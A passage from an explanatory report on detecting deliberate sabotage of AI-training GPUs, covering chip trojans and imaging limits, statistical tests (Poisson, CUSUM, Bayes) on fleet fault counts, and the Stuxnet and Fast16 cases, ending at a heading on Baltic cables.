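Steffen Becker, one of Puschner's co-authors (not the Georg Becker of the 2013 trojan), suggested that better images and better software could catch the changes the team had missed. Dorschel and colleagues, who included him and two other members of the earlier team, tested new software on the same images. They identified each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the small vertical connections between layers. For any two types, they calculated a similarity score:

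similarity = matched vias ÷ total vias in both cells

Two cells with 16 vias between them, of which 12 line up, score 0.75. Two cells that look identical score 1.

The new software found all of Puschner's changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But the results also showed that those changes had been fairly easy to find, because Puschner's team had not looked for the most similar cells to swap. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cells had identical patterns of vias but performed different operations. There was one such pair at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and none at 65 nm. The software could not reliably tell apart the closest pairs, most of which were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

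Dorschel and colleagues tested whether this mattered by designing two versions of a small processor in which a few swapped cells disabled a basic security check. They simulated the designs without manufacturing them. The 28 nm version needed only two swaps, and neither would have been visible in images like Puschner's.

Sharper images of the same features would not reveal a swap between cells that look identical. Dorschel and colleagues accept that imaging the dopants, as Sugawara and colleagues did, could distinguish some of these pairs, though imaging a whole chip this way would be costly. They didn't test whether electrical measurements would work. They also point out that chip designers can avoid these cells, which protects future chips but not those already in service.

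The example trojan permanently disabled a security check, so it would become obvious when a program gained access it shouldn't have. A trojan that stayed dormant until some condition occurred would need many more changes to the chip. A trojan meant to damage training covertly would probably need to stay dormant too, since a GPU that always calculated wrongly would fail its factory tests. The extra changes could make the tampering easier to find with a microscope.

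### Chips as advanced as current GPUs

Current data-centre GPUs are built on much newer nodes than 28 nm. Their transistors, called FinFETs, are much smaller and stand up from the surface like fins. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on working out a chip's circuitry from the finished product or its configuration files. Only four dealt with physically examining FinFET chips, and none covered the newer gate-all-around transistors that manufacturers have begun to produce. They conclude that investigators cannot properly verify chips from current nodes.

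That conclusion applies to published research. The review left out papers mainly about trojans and couldn't include classified work. Karadağ and colleagues say that this kind of analysis takes equipment worth millions of dollars and is mostly done by national security and supply-chain agencies, so some governments may be able to do more than the literature suggests. Published results also deserve some caution, because the reviewers could reproduce the main findings with only seven of the 30 sets of data or software released with papers.

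Preparing a chip for imaging can go wrong at any stage and cannot be undone, so perfect results require several samples of the same chip. Technicians often first cut one sample in half just to measure its layers. Investigators with a single bad GPU can practise on healthy GPUs of the same model, but if only one GPU has the alteration, they get one attempt at preparing its chip.

X-ray imaging might eventually avoid this. *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* (Argyriou, 2026) reports that scientists have made three-dimensional X-ray images of 16 nm FinFET chips at a resolution of 18.9 nm, and that a later method reached 4 nm. Argyriou suggests using such images to check that chips made overseas match their designs. His article argues for funding the large facilities that produce these X-rays, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about their use.

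The 4 nm result showed individual transistors, according to the abstract of *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024). But the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that the sample was a piece less than 5 micrometres across, cut from a commercial chip. A large GPU chip covers about 800 square millimetres, roughly 40 million times the area of that piece. Cutting out the sample destroyed the chip, although X-rays themselves need not.

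Scaling up is hard because sharper images take far more radiation. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* gives the rule that the number of X-ray photons needed for a given volume grows with the inverse fourth power of the resolution:

photons needed ∝ 1 ÷ resolution⁴

Imaging the same volume at 4 nm instead of 18.9 nm therefore takes about 500 times as many photons. Better methods have offset some of the extra imaging time, and Argyriou says the 4 nm technique collects data 170 times faster than before, but nobody has published a complete image of a modern GPU at close to this resolution.

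Investigators may not need the chip's original design to find signs of tampering. Lei and colleagues traced one GPU's errors to a single unit, number 94, so a laboratory could concentrate on that unit and compare it with its neighbours, since a GPU contains many copies of the same circuit. If unit 94 differed from all the other copies and was the only one making errors, that would be a significant finding. The comparison would fail if somebody had altered all the copies in the same way, or if the cause lay elsewhere on the chip.

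Finding no tampering in one GPU would not show that the rest of its delivery is unaltered. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could alter only some of the chips in a batch. If it altered 1% of them and investigators destroyed ten at random to examine them, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten were normal. Investigators can't examine many chips, because each one takes a lot of time and resources to prepare and photograph, as *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes. They should therefore choose GPUs that have already made errors.

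### When somebody else owns the design

Puschner's team had the design files because one of its members had designed the chips. A state that runs foreign GPUs normally doesn't have the design files for them. The vendor treats the files as trade secrets, and its government might forbid it to share them. In the most sensitive case, that government is also the one suspected of sabotage. For example, ByteDance, a Chinese company, has tested its GPUs with diagnostics from Nvidia, an American company. If Chinese investigators suspected American sabotage of Nvidia hardware, they would need Nvidia's help to compare the chip with its design.

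Even if the vendor provided the files, the investigators would have to decide whether to trust them. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the tampering happened after the design left the design company. If somebody had altered the design before then, the chip would match the files and the comparison would not reveal the tampering. Firmware attestation has the same weakness, since the manufacturer also supplies the reference.

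Investigators could try to reconstruct the circuitry from the chip alone, but that is much harder than checking it against a design. They would have to identify billions of transistors, trace the connections between them and work out what each part was for. An odd circuit might be a trojan or an undocumented test feature. Karadağ and colleagues add that legal restrictions make it hard for researchers to share chip images and designs, so outside experts may not be able to check the result.

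A state in this position can still compare GPUs that it bought at different times or through different suppliers. A difference between deliveries might reveal tampering on the way to the buyer, although vendors also revise their chips without changing the product's name. The state can also show other governments that a GPU returns wrong results, and let them repeat the calculation. Proving that a circuit was never part of the design would usually require the vendor's cooperation.

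## Testing whether faults explain the pattern

If examining a single chip doesn't show whether it was sabotaged, an investigator can look at the whole fleet. Damaging one GPU in 100,000 would achieve very little, so a saboteur has to damage many. The damaged GPUs may then be too numerous, or too concentrated in one place, for ordinary faults to explain.

### How many faulty GPUs are too many?

The investigator should count newly faulty GPUs rather than incidents. At ByteDance's rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 incidents in a 30-day month, and a single bad GPU could raise that total above 50 by corrupting training 15 times before anyone removed it. Unconfirmed warnings are even less suitable to count. Three of the 21 warnings that Lei and colleagues recorded came from different GPUs early in training, when the numbers passing through a model can be unusual even on healthy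 hardware.

The same fleet should expect about 27 newly faulty GPUs a month, or 26.7 before rounding, but the actual number will vary by chance. If each GPU has a small probability of becoming faulty, and one GPU's fault doesn't make another's more likely, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* newly faulty GPUs is:

P(*k*) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

Here λ is the expected number, e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Zheng and colleagues describe defective GPUs in their fleet as rare and independent, which the formula requires. With λ at 26.7, about 96% of months would have between 17 and 37 newly faulty GPUs.

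Suppose the operator wants an alarm that goes off by chance in fewer than 1% of months. The lowest count that works is 40, which faults alone would reach or exceed in 0.99% of months, or about once in eight and a half years. An alarm at 39 would go off by chance in 1.5% of months.

Suppose somebody sabotages ten GPUs every month and the operator finds all of them. The alarm goes off if ordinary faults supply the other 30, which happens in 29% of months. The sabotage would therefore last three and a half months on average before the alarm went off, and would have about a 13% chance of lasting more than six months. If the operator finds only seven of the ten, the alarm goes off in only 13% of months.

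### Adding up the months

A monthly alarm wastes evidence, because a count of 39 in January has no effect on how the operator judges February. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. Hospitals use CUSUM tests to notice when patients start doing worse. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains a version that gives each operation a score. A death raises the running total and a survival lowers it, but the total can never fall below zero. Without that floor, a surgeon's long good record could push the total so far down that it would hide a later decline.

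A fleet operator could use this rule:

new total = old total + newly faulty GPUs this month − 32 (or zero, if the result is negative)

A count of 31 is slightly more probable with no sabotage than with ten sabotaged GPUs, and at 32 the reverse is true. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 9, false alarms come about once in 98 months, almost the same rate as for the monthly alarm.

Suppose the operator finds 35, 36 and 34 newly faulty GPUs in three successive months. None of these counts reaches 40, so the monthly alarm never goes off. The running total rises to 3, then 7, then 9, and the CUSUM alarm goes off in the third month.

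The table gives the average wait for an alarm, assuming that the operator finds every sabotaged GPU and that the CUSUM total starts at zero.

| Sabotaged GPUs per month | Monthly alarm at 40 | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 102 months | 98 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 3.5 months | 2.6 months |

The CUSUM test reduces the time sabotage goes undetected by about a quarter when someone sabotages ten GPUs a month, and by more than a third when they sabotage five. A test designed for smaller increases would detect sabotage of five GPUs a month even sooner, but would usually take longer to detect a large attack.

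A sudden fall in the count also deserves attention, because somebody may have switched off or damaged the detector. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used a two-sided chart to track the share of newborn babies with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. One side tested for a 50% rise in the odds of a low score, and the other tested for a halving of the odds.

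### A background rate that moves

These calculations treat the average of 26.7 a month as exact, but it is an estimate based on 13 GPUs. The true average for such a fleet could be anywhere from about 14 to 46 a month. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the alarm threshold from 40 to between 52 and 55, depending on the statistical method. If the true average were still 26.7, ten sabotaged GPUs a month would trigger the alarm at this higher threshold less than once in 250 months. A test that uses another fleet's small sample as its baseline would therefore almost never detect an attack of this size.

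After a year at the same rate, the operator would have recorded about 320 faulty GPUs and could use those records to lower the alarm threshold to about 41. But any sabotage during that year would already be part of the baseline.

The rate can also change for innocent reasons. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) counted failures of all kinds, not just silent corruption, that hit large jobs on two of Meta's clusters over 11 months. On the larger cluster, with about 16,000 GPUs, the failure rate varied from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 node-days (a node is a server with eight GPUs). A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023. In spring 2024, a new check on connections to file storage made failed connections a leading category. A few machines with bad network links pushed the rate up again that summer.

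Kokolis and colleagues point out that a new check tends to raise the apparent failure rate because it reveals problems that were probably already there. The two clusters had 6.50 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 node-days, although they followed the same design template. Different workloads may explain some of the gap. The rate of silent corruption may be steadier than the overall failure rate, but changes in software, workload and detection could affect it too.

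An innocent rise of ten faulty GPUs a month would set off the alarm about as often as ten sabotaged GPUs. Separate baselines for GPUs of different ages would reduce such false alarms, because many faults appear only after about a year of use. (Sibanda and Sibanda did something similar with births, monitoring first-time mothers separately from women who had given birth before.)

As an illustration, suppose 60,000 GPUs have a rate of 0.2 new faults per million GPU-hours, and another 40,000, all nearly a year old, have a rate of 0.8. In 30 days the two groups run for 43.2 million and 28.8 million GPU-hours, so the operator should expect:

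(43.2 × 0.2) + (28.8 × 0.8) ≈ 31.7

An operator who still expected 26.7 would see five more than that every month and might suspect sabotage, although the cause was aging GPUs.

It's less clear how often to update the baseline. An average over the last 12 months adjusts for ageing, but it would also adjust to sabotage that starts with one GPU a month and slowly increases. A fixed baseline would expose that increase but give false alarms as the fleet ages. A reasonable compromise is to change the baseline only when engineers can explain why the fault rate has changed. For example, when they install a better detector, they can run the old one alongside it for a month or two and measure how many of the extra faults only the new one finds.

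### Where the faulty GPUs are

The number of faulty GPUs can be normal even when their distribution across the fleet is odd. Suppose an operator finds 27 newly faulty GPUs, as expected, but nine of them came from a single delivery that makes up a tenth of the fleet. If faults occurred at random, that delivery would have about 2.7 of them on average, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 1,100.

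A cluster like this suggests a common cause, one that affects many devices. It doesn't show that the cause was deliberate, because every grouping an investigator is likely to try also has an innocent explanation.

| Faulty GPUs share | Possible sabotage | Innocent common cause | A comparison that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manufacturing batch | Tampering at the factory | A flaw in one production run | GPUs from the same batch at other companies |
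| A supplier | Tampering during assembly or delivery | A different design, power setting or level of software maturity | GPUs of the same model from another supplier |
| A firmware version | A malicious update | A bug, or new voltage or clock settings | The old version on half of the affected GPUs |
| A site | Interference with power or cooling | Heat, dust or power swings | Some of the same GPUs at another site |
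| A technician | An insider | Careless handling, or assignment to the worst racks | Fault rates in those racks before the technician's first visit |
| An important job | An attack on a valuable training run | Heavier use and closer monitoring | Fault rates per GPU-hour on other jobs with the same checks |

Meta's fleet shows how easily faults could cluster by supplier. Meta trains recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, on both Nvidia B200 GPUs and tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MI350X is the first AMD GPU Meta has used for training on this scale. Meta runs it at up to 1,000 watts and the B200 at up to 750 watts, on the same air-cooled platform. If one make had more faults than the other, the design, the power level and the newer software would all be possible causes to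 consider before sabotage.

A faulty firmware update and a malicious one both reach many GPUs at about the same time, so they are hard to tell apart. Kokolis and colleagues traced one group of GPU timeouts to a mistake in new code, which a driver patch fixed. An operator can test an update by first installing it on a randomly chosen half of the GPUs. If only that half gets worse, the update is almost certainly responsible, because both halves should have about the same mix of ages, sites and suppliers. Engineers would still have to read the update's code to judge whether the harmful change was deliberate.

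Power problems could make errors cluster by both site and job. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts and found that rapid swings in demand were wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. Training causes the worst swings because all the GPUs speed up and slow down together. The founder of a company developing equipment to manage these swings said that a 1-gigawatt site may briefly draw 1.5 gigawatts.

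The evidence that power swings harm GPUs is weaker. One executive told Malik that cracked or worn equipment can cause arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors, and that these could damage AI chips. Nobody in the article connects power swings with silent corruption, but the link is plausible enough that an investigator who finds a cluster of corruption around a site's biggest training run should check the power logs first.

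Important jobs also have more faults because they are large. A job that uses 60% of the fleet's GPU-hours should have about 16 of the 27 newly faulty GPUs. It will probably have more, because operators tend to monitor their most valuable runs more closely and so find more of the faults.

These groupings often overlap. One delivery may go to one site, where one team installs it with one version of the firmware. The same nine faulty GPUs would then stand out by batch, site, technician and firmware, but this overlap would still be only one piece of evidence. To separate the causes, the investigator needs GPUs that share some of these features but not others, such as GPUs from the same delivery that went to a different site. Kokolis and colleagues recommend this kind of elimination for failures in general, since the same symptom can have many causes.

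### The hazard of testing many groupings

An investigator who looks at enough groupings will find a suspicious one by chance. Suppose a fleet has 200 groupings, counting every batch, supplier, firmware version, site, technician and major job, and each is tested once a month. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, faults alone will produce about two alarms a month. If the tests were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month.

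English hospitals have the same problem. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a CUSUM system that has monitored death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every acute non-specialist hospital trust in the National Health Service since 2007. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each chart, every trust would get about one false alarm a month. Staff assess each alert before sending it out. The system was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

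The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 200 tests and an overall rate of 1%, each test may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The delivery with nine of the 27 faulty GPUs would then need 11 to count as suspicious. This reduces false alarms, but it would also miss a real problem that produced only nine faulty GPUs.

The investigator can also use one month's data to find a suspect and the next month's to test it. If a search in March points to one delivery, they can examine only that delivery in April. If April brings another 27 newly faulty GPUs and at least seven are from that delivery, the probability of a count that high by chance is about 1.5%. The investigator doesn't need to correct this figure, because they chose the test in advance. The disadvantage is that the test takes another month, during which the saboteur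 may stop. With either approach, the investigator should record every grouping they tried, since an accused state's experts would ask.

### From a pattern to a probability

An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that sabotage is 99% likely. The 1% is the probability of an alarm if there were only faults. The investigator wants the probability of sabotage given the alarm, and that also depends on how likely sabotage was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

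odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was sabotage than if there were only faults. The prior is the probability of sabotage before considering the evidence. Nobody has good data for estimating the prior for this kind of sabotage, so every prior used here is illustrative.

If the prior probability of sabotage is 1 in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999. Evidence ten times more probable under sabotage than under faults changes the odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Evidence a thousand times more probable changes them to 1,000 to 999, or about 50%. The table shows how much the result depends on the prior.

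| Illustrative prior | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Two analysts who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether sabotage is likely if they start with different priors. An intelligence agency that knows of a hostile plan has good reason to start with a higher prior for sabotage than an engineer who has only seen worn chips.

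The monthly alarm is fairly weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose the operator finds 40 newly faulty GPUs. If somebody sabotaged ten, ordinary faults must account for the other 30, and the probability of exactly 30 ordinary faults is 6.0%. If there was no sabotage, all 40 must be ordinary faults, and the probability of that is 0.37%. The likelihood ratio is about 16, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only 1.6%. A count of 27 has a likelihood ratio of about 0.16, so it is evidence against the sabotage of ten GPUs.

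Clusters can seem like much stronger evidence of sabotage than they are if the investigator considers only independent wear as the alternative. Suppose sabotage of a delivery would produce a cluster like the nine in 27 half the time. Independent faults would produce one about once in 1,100 months, so the likelihood ratio seems to be around 570, which raises a prior probability of sabotage of 1 in 1,000 to 36%. But bad batches can also cause clusters without sabotage. If an innocent manufacturing flaw caused a cluster like this in even one month in 40, the ratio would fall to about 19 and the probability of sabotage to 1.9%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often innocent common causes occur, and an operator with a short history will have little idea of that rate.

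Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. For instance, Tung and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors in their simulated GPU faults changed a single bit. If one GPU makes 20 single-bit errors, a single defect probably caused them all, so together they provide little more evidence than one error would. Treating them as independent would give 0.4²⁰ and wrongly put the odds against a natural fault at about 90 million to one.

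A likelihood ratio in the thousands favoring sabotage over faults would probably require physical evidence, such as firmware that matches none of the manufacturer's versions and changes results only during large training runs. A suspicious pattern across the fleet is still useful for choosing which GPUs to examine. A government would have to decide separately how probable sabotage must be before it accuses anyone.

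### What a saboteur gives up by imitating faults

A saboteur who understands these tests will try to make the damage resemble ordinary faults. The closer the resemblance, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1. At 1, the evidence is equally probable with and without sabotage, so the investigator's probability of sabotage stays at the prior no matter how much data they collect.

We can calculate how quickly the monthly counts would expose different amounts of sabotage. Let λ₀ be the expected count from faults alone and λ₁ the expected count with sabotage. If sabotage is taking place, the natural logarithm (ln) of the likelihood ratio grows each month by an average of:

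λ₁ × ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

| Sabotaged GPUs per month | Increase over faults alone | Typical monthly growth of the likelihood ratio | Months to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | × 5.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 19% | × 1.6 | 16 |
| 2 | 7% | × 1.08 | 95 |

Halving the number of sabotaged GPUs makes the evidence take about four times as long to accumulate. The table is also based on a steady background rate that the operator knows exactly. In real fleets the rate drifts, so two sabotaged GPUs a month would probably never stand out. An operator can't rule out sabotage on that scale by counting, but it would add only about 7% to the faults the operator already manages.

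A saboteur who avoids clusters also has to damage more GPUs. Suppose they want to spoil a training run that uses a tenth of the fleet. If they spread the damage evenly across every batch and site, only about one in ten of the damaged GPUs will be working on that run. To get ten faulty GPUs into it, they would have to sabotage about 100 across the fleet. That is nearly four times the normal monthly number of new faults, and the operator would notice it immediately. Concentrating the damage on the target run would keep the total lower but create a visible cluster.

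The errors must also look natural, which usually limits the saboteur to small errors that training can absorb, or occasional large ones at moments the saboteur doesn't choose. The saboteur must also know what is normal for the victim's fleet, because copying ByteDance's figures could produce an obvious excess in a fleet with more reliable GPUs.

Operators can make it harder for sabotage to pass as ordinary faults by lowering the rate of those faults. If better screening halved the expected count to 13.4 a month, the 1% alarm threshold could drop from 40 to 24. Ten sabotaged GPUs would then trigger the alarm in 47% of months instead of 29%.

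A saboteur who only wants to cause delay gives up the least by imitating natural faults, because rare, natural-looking errors also take engineers the longest to trace.

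## Past cases of hidden sabotage and suspected sabotage

Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the best-documented case of sabotage hidden among ordinary breakdowns. Investigators took about three years to find it, and two decades to explain Fast16, which falsified engineers' simulations. In the Baltic Sea, by contrast, ships often break cables by accident, and governments have suspected sabotage that they could not prove.

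### Stuxnet: machines that already broke

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it very fast inside a tube called a rotor. At its Natanz plant, Iran used an old design, the IR-1, that it never managed to run reliably. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran made up for this by building centrifuges faster than they crashed. When one began to vibrate, a protection system closed its valves to isolate it, and engineers could replace it while the others kept running. Isolated centrifuges appeared as grey dots on the control-room screens, and the dots are visible in press photographs that Iran released. When equipment fails every week, staff have little reason to investigate another failure.

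Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, give a figure for normal breakage. They worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, told them that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak in November 2009, so in 90 days Iran should have expected at most about:

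8,692 × 0.10 × (90 ÷ 365) ≈ 214 broken centrifuges

Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. If it did so within 90 days, that was nearly five times the upper figure, far too many to be due to chance.

The IAEA's inspection reports also show where the trouble was. Iran connected its centrifuges in cascades of 164 and grouped 18 cascades into a module. The table tracks the second module, A26.

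| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first module, A24, had 17 or 18 cascades enriching on each of those dates. The 11 cascades out of service in January held 1,804 centrifuges, though some of these may not have broken.

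The plant's total output did not reveal this. Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while a large part of A26 was shut down. Production was still far below the centrifuges' design capacity, but Iran's output had always been poor.

A cluster of failures in one module also had possible innocent causes. Albright and colleagues considered whether a batch of centrifuges had been badly made or badly assembled. They thought it would be unusual for the second module to be worse than the first, and a manufacturing flaw would not explain why the centrifuges ran well until mid-2009 and then failed. Another possibility was that A24 contained imported centrifuges and A26 was the first module built from Iranian parts. That would have required about 2,500 more imports than Iran and Pakistan had acknowledged, and there was no evidence of them. These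 objections are reasonable and make the innocent explanations less likely, but they don't rule them out.

A smaller attack would have been much harder to detect. The 10% figure was an upper estimate of the normal breakage rate. If the true rate was 5%, ordinary breakage over 90 days would have been about 107 centrifuges, and a saboteur could have broken another 107 without exceeding what outsiders considered normal.

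### How the cause of the breakage came to light

According to Zero Day, a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran in autumn 2007. That year, someone submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, but Langner reports that no antivirus company understood it at the time.

The attackers released a different version in 2009. It could copy itself between computers and used several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which made it far more conspicuous to security researchers. In 2010 it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other machines, and VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, came across it. Langner thinks the earlier version might never have been discovered without this one.

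The IAEA had reported the shutdown in A26 in February 2010. Albright and colleagues proposed Stuxnet as the cause that December, once they could compare the inspection data with published analyses of the code. In 2008, an official from a government that tracked Iran's programme had told the institute that the IR-1's nominal frequency was 1,064 hertz, or turns per second. Stuxnet returned the motors to exactly that frequency after slowing them down. Its top setting, 1,410 hertz, was close to the speed at which the rotor would fly apart. Malware written for some other factory would be very unlikely to contain both numbers.

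Stuxnet's code was much better evidence of what the attackers intended than of how much damage they did. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor controls that Stuxnet targeted, because Iran had not declared them to the IAEA. Langner adds that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

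Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. In November 2010, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that staff had stopped the virus before it could do harm. Six days later, President Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. His admission supports the case for sabotage, but both men had reasons to play down the damage.

The institute became more confident over the following year. In December 2010 it called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but said questions remained. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that by February the institute believed Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges deployed. In October, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated the destruction as a fact, but the number was still based on inspection data and replacement figures. The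 institute's February report, as quoted by the Iran Times, estimated that accidents during routine operation had broken about another 1,000, as many as the sabotage had.

### Slow wear instead of sudden destruction

Langner argues that the attackers could have wrecked the plant but chose not to. The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, which put more stress on the rotors, and replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop so that operators saw nothing unusual. It also monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the pressure destroyed them. Letting the pressure keep rising would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily.

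The 2009 version changed the rotors' speed instead. It did not interfere with the protection system, although it still contained code from the earlier version that could have disabled it. Langner sees this as further evidence that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early.

In the summer of 2010, Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that Stuxnet's slow damage set the nuclear programme back by two years, and that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have set it back any longer. The slow damage also made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

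The damage may also have been limited because destroying centrifuges through a cyberattack is harder than people thought, as the institute suggested in February 2011. Langner himself accepts that the pressure attack may have achieved nothing, which could be why the attackers changed their method. The automatic stop is good evidence of restraint in the first version. The evidence for the second version is mixed, because Albright and colleagues calculated that its bursts of high speed probably ended just short of the speed that would certainly break a rotor, but could still have destroyed many rotors through vibration.

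The attackers also became less careful. Langner points out that the 2009 version suspended the plant's normal control program for up to an hour at a time, which experienced engineers would sooner or later have noticed. They might even have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. An investigator at Natanz who looked directly at the controllers could therefore have found the sabotage much sooner than one who kept counting broken centrifuges. Langner's own laboratory found abnormal data traffic within hours of starting to look.

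### Fast16: computers that agreed on the wrong answer

Fast16 changed the results of engineering simulations while leaving the computers in working order. The known version has a compilation timestamp of 30 August 2005. Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne described it publicly in April 2026. They thought it was probably aimed at one of three simulation programs. A month later, Symantec confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, and identified another target, AUTODYN. Engineers use both programs for ordinary work such as crash tests, and also to simulate explosives.

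Fast16 interfered only with detailed simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material became denser than uranium can get without a shock wave compressing it. It then lowered calculated values such as pressure. Most other work on the same computer would have been correct, so a routine test of the machine would have found no problem.

The engineers had no obvious reason to suspect sabotage, because failed designs are normal in weapons research. If the target was Iran, failures would have been especially easy to believe, because its weapons programme had design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge before 2003, according to documents that Israel obtained in 2018. David Albright told Zero Day that lowering the correct values by 1 to 5% would probably not have looked odd on the engineers' graphs, but could still have convinced them that a design had failed.

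Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network, so repeating a simulation on a second computer there would produce the same wrong result. The SentinelOne researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), concluded that the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) reports an interview in which Guerrero-Saade said the idea was "to drive these people nuts". Comparing results between GPUs likewise cannot reveal an error that all of them make.

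The engineers may have tried changing the software too. Fast16 contained instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to the older version when they saw strange results, and that the attackers then added support for it. If so, switching versions was a sensible test, but the attackers knew enough about the engineers' work to defeat it.

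Two other tests might have exposed the sabotage. Repeating the calculation on a protected or isolated computer could have given the correct answer, because Fast16 stayed within the local network and didn't spread to computers on which it found any of 18 security products. An expert might also have noticed that the altered pressure no longer fitted other quantities in the same simulation. A checksum on a matrix multiplication works on the same principle. It isn't known whether anybody tried either test.

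### What is proven about Fast16, and what is inferred

Researchers took more than 20 years to recognise Fast16, and they depended on a leak to do it. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and one of them contained a reference to Fast16. Somebody uploaded a sample of Fast16 to VirusTotal that October. Guerrero-Saade found it in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and Kamluk used AI to analyse the code. The sample had been available to security companies for about eight and a half years when the two published their findings.

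The analysis settled how Fast16 behaves, because other researchers can examine the same file. The evidence about who used it and against whom is weaker.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| It falsifies certain explosives simulations | The code, and Symantec's tests of it | Proven |
| It spreads within a network so that computers agree | The code | Proven as a capability |
| Somebody used it against a real target | The mention in the NSA tools, and support for successive software versions | Likely |
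| The target was Iran | The date, the focus on uranium, and the use of both programs in Iran | Plausible, but other countries remain possible |
| The United States or an ally made it | The mention in the NSA tools, and similarities to Stuxnet | Inferred |
| It delayed a weapons programme | No published account from a victim | Unknown |

News reports did not always distinguish between what was known about the Fast16 malware and what was suspected. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* states that attackers used it in 2005, but Zero Day says its release date is unknown, and a timestamp shows only when somebody built the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* says the malware appears to have been designed to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, although the SentinelOne researchers had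 not yet confirmed which software it targeted.

Even after Symantec's analysis, experts were more careful about naming the target than some of the reporting was. Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, but quotes Albright saying he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, republished as Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran a credible target. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military did not respond.

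Nobody writes code like Fast16 by mistake, so an accident is no longer a serious explanation for it. An analyst can be almost certain that it is a sabotage tool but still be fairly unsure who made it.

### The Baltic cables: accidents that look like sabotage

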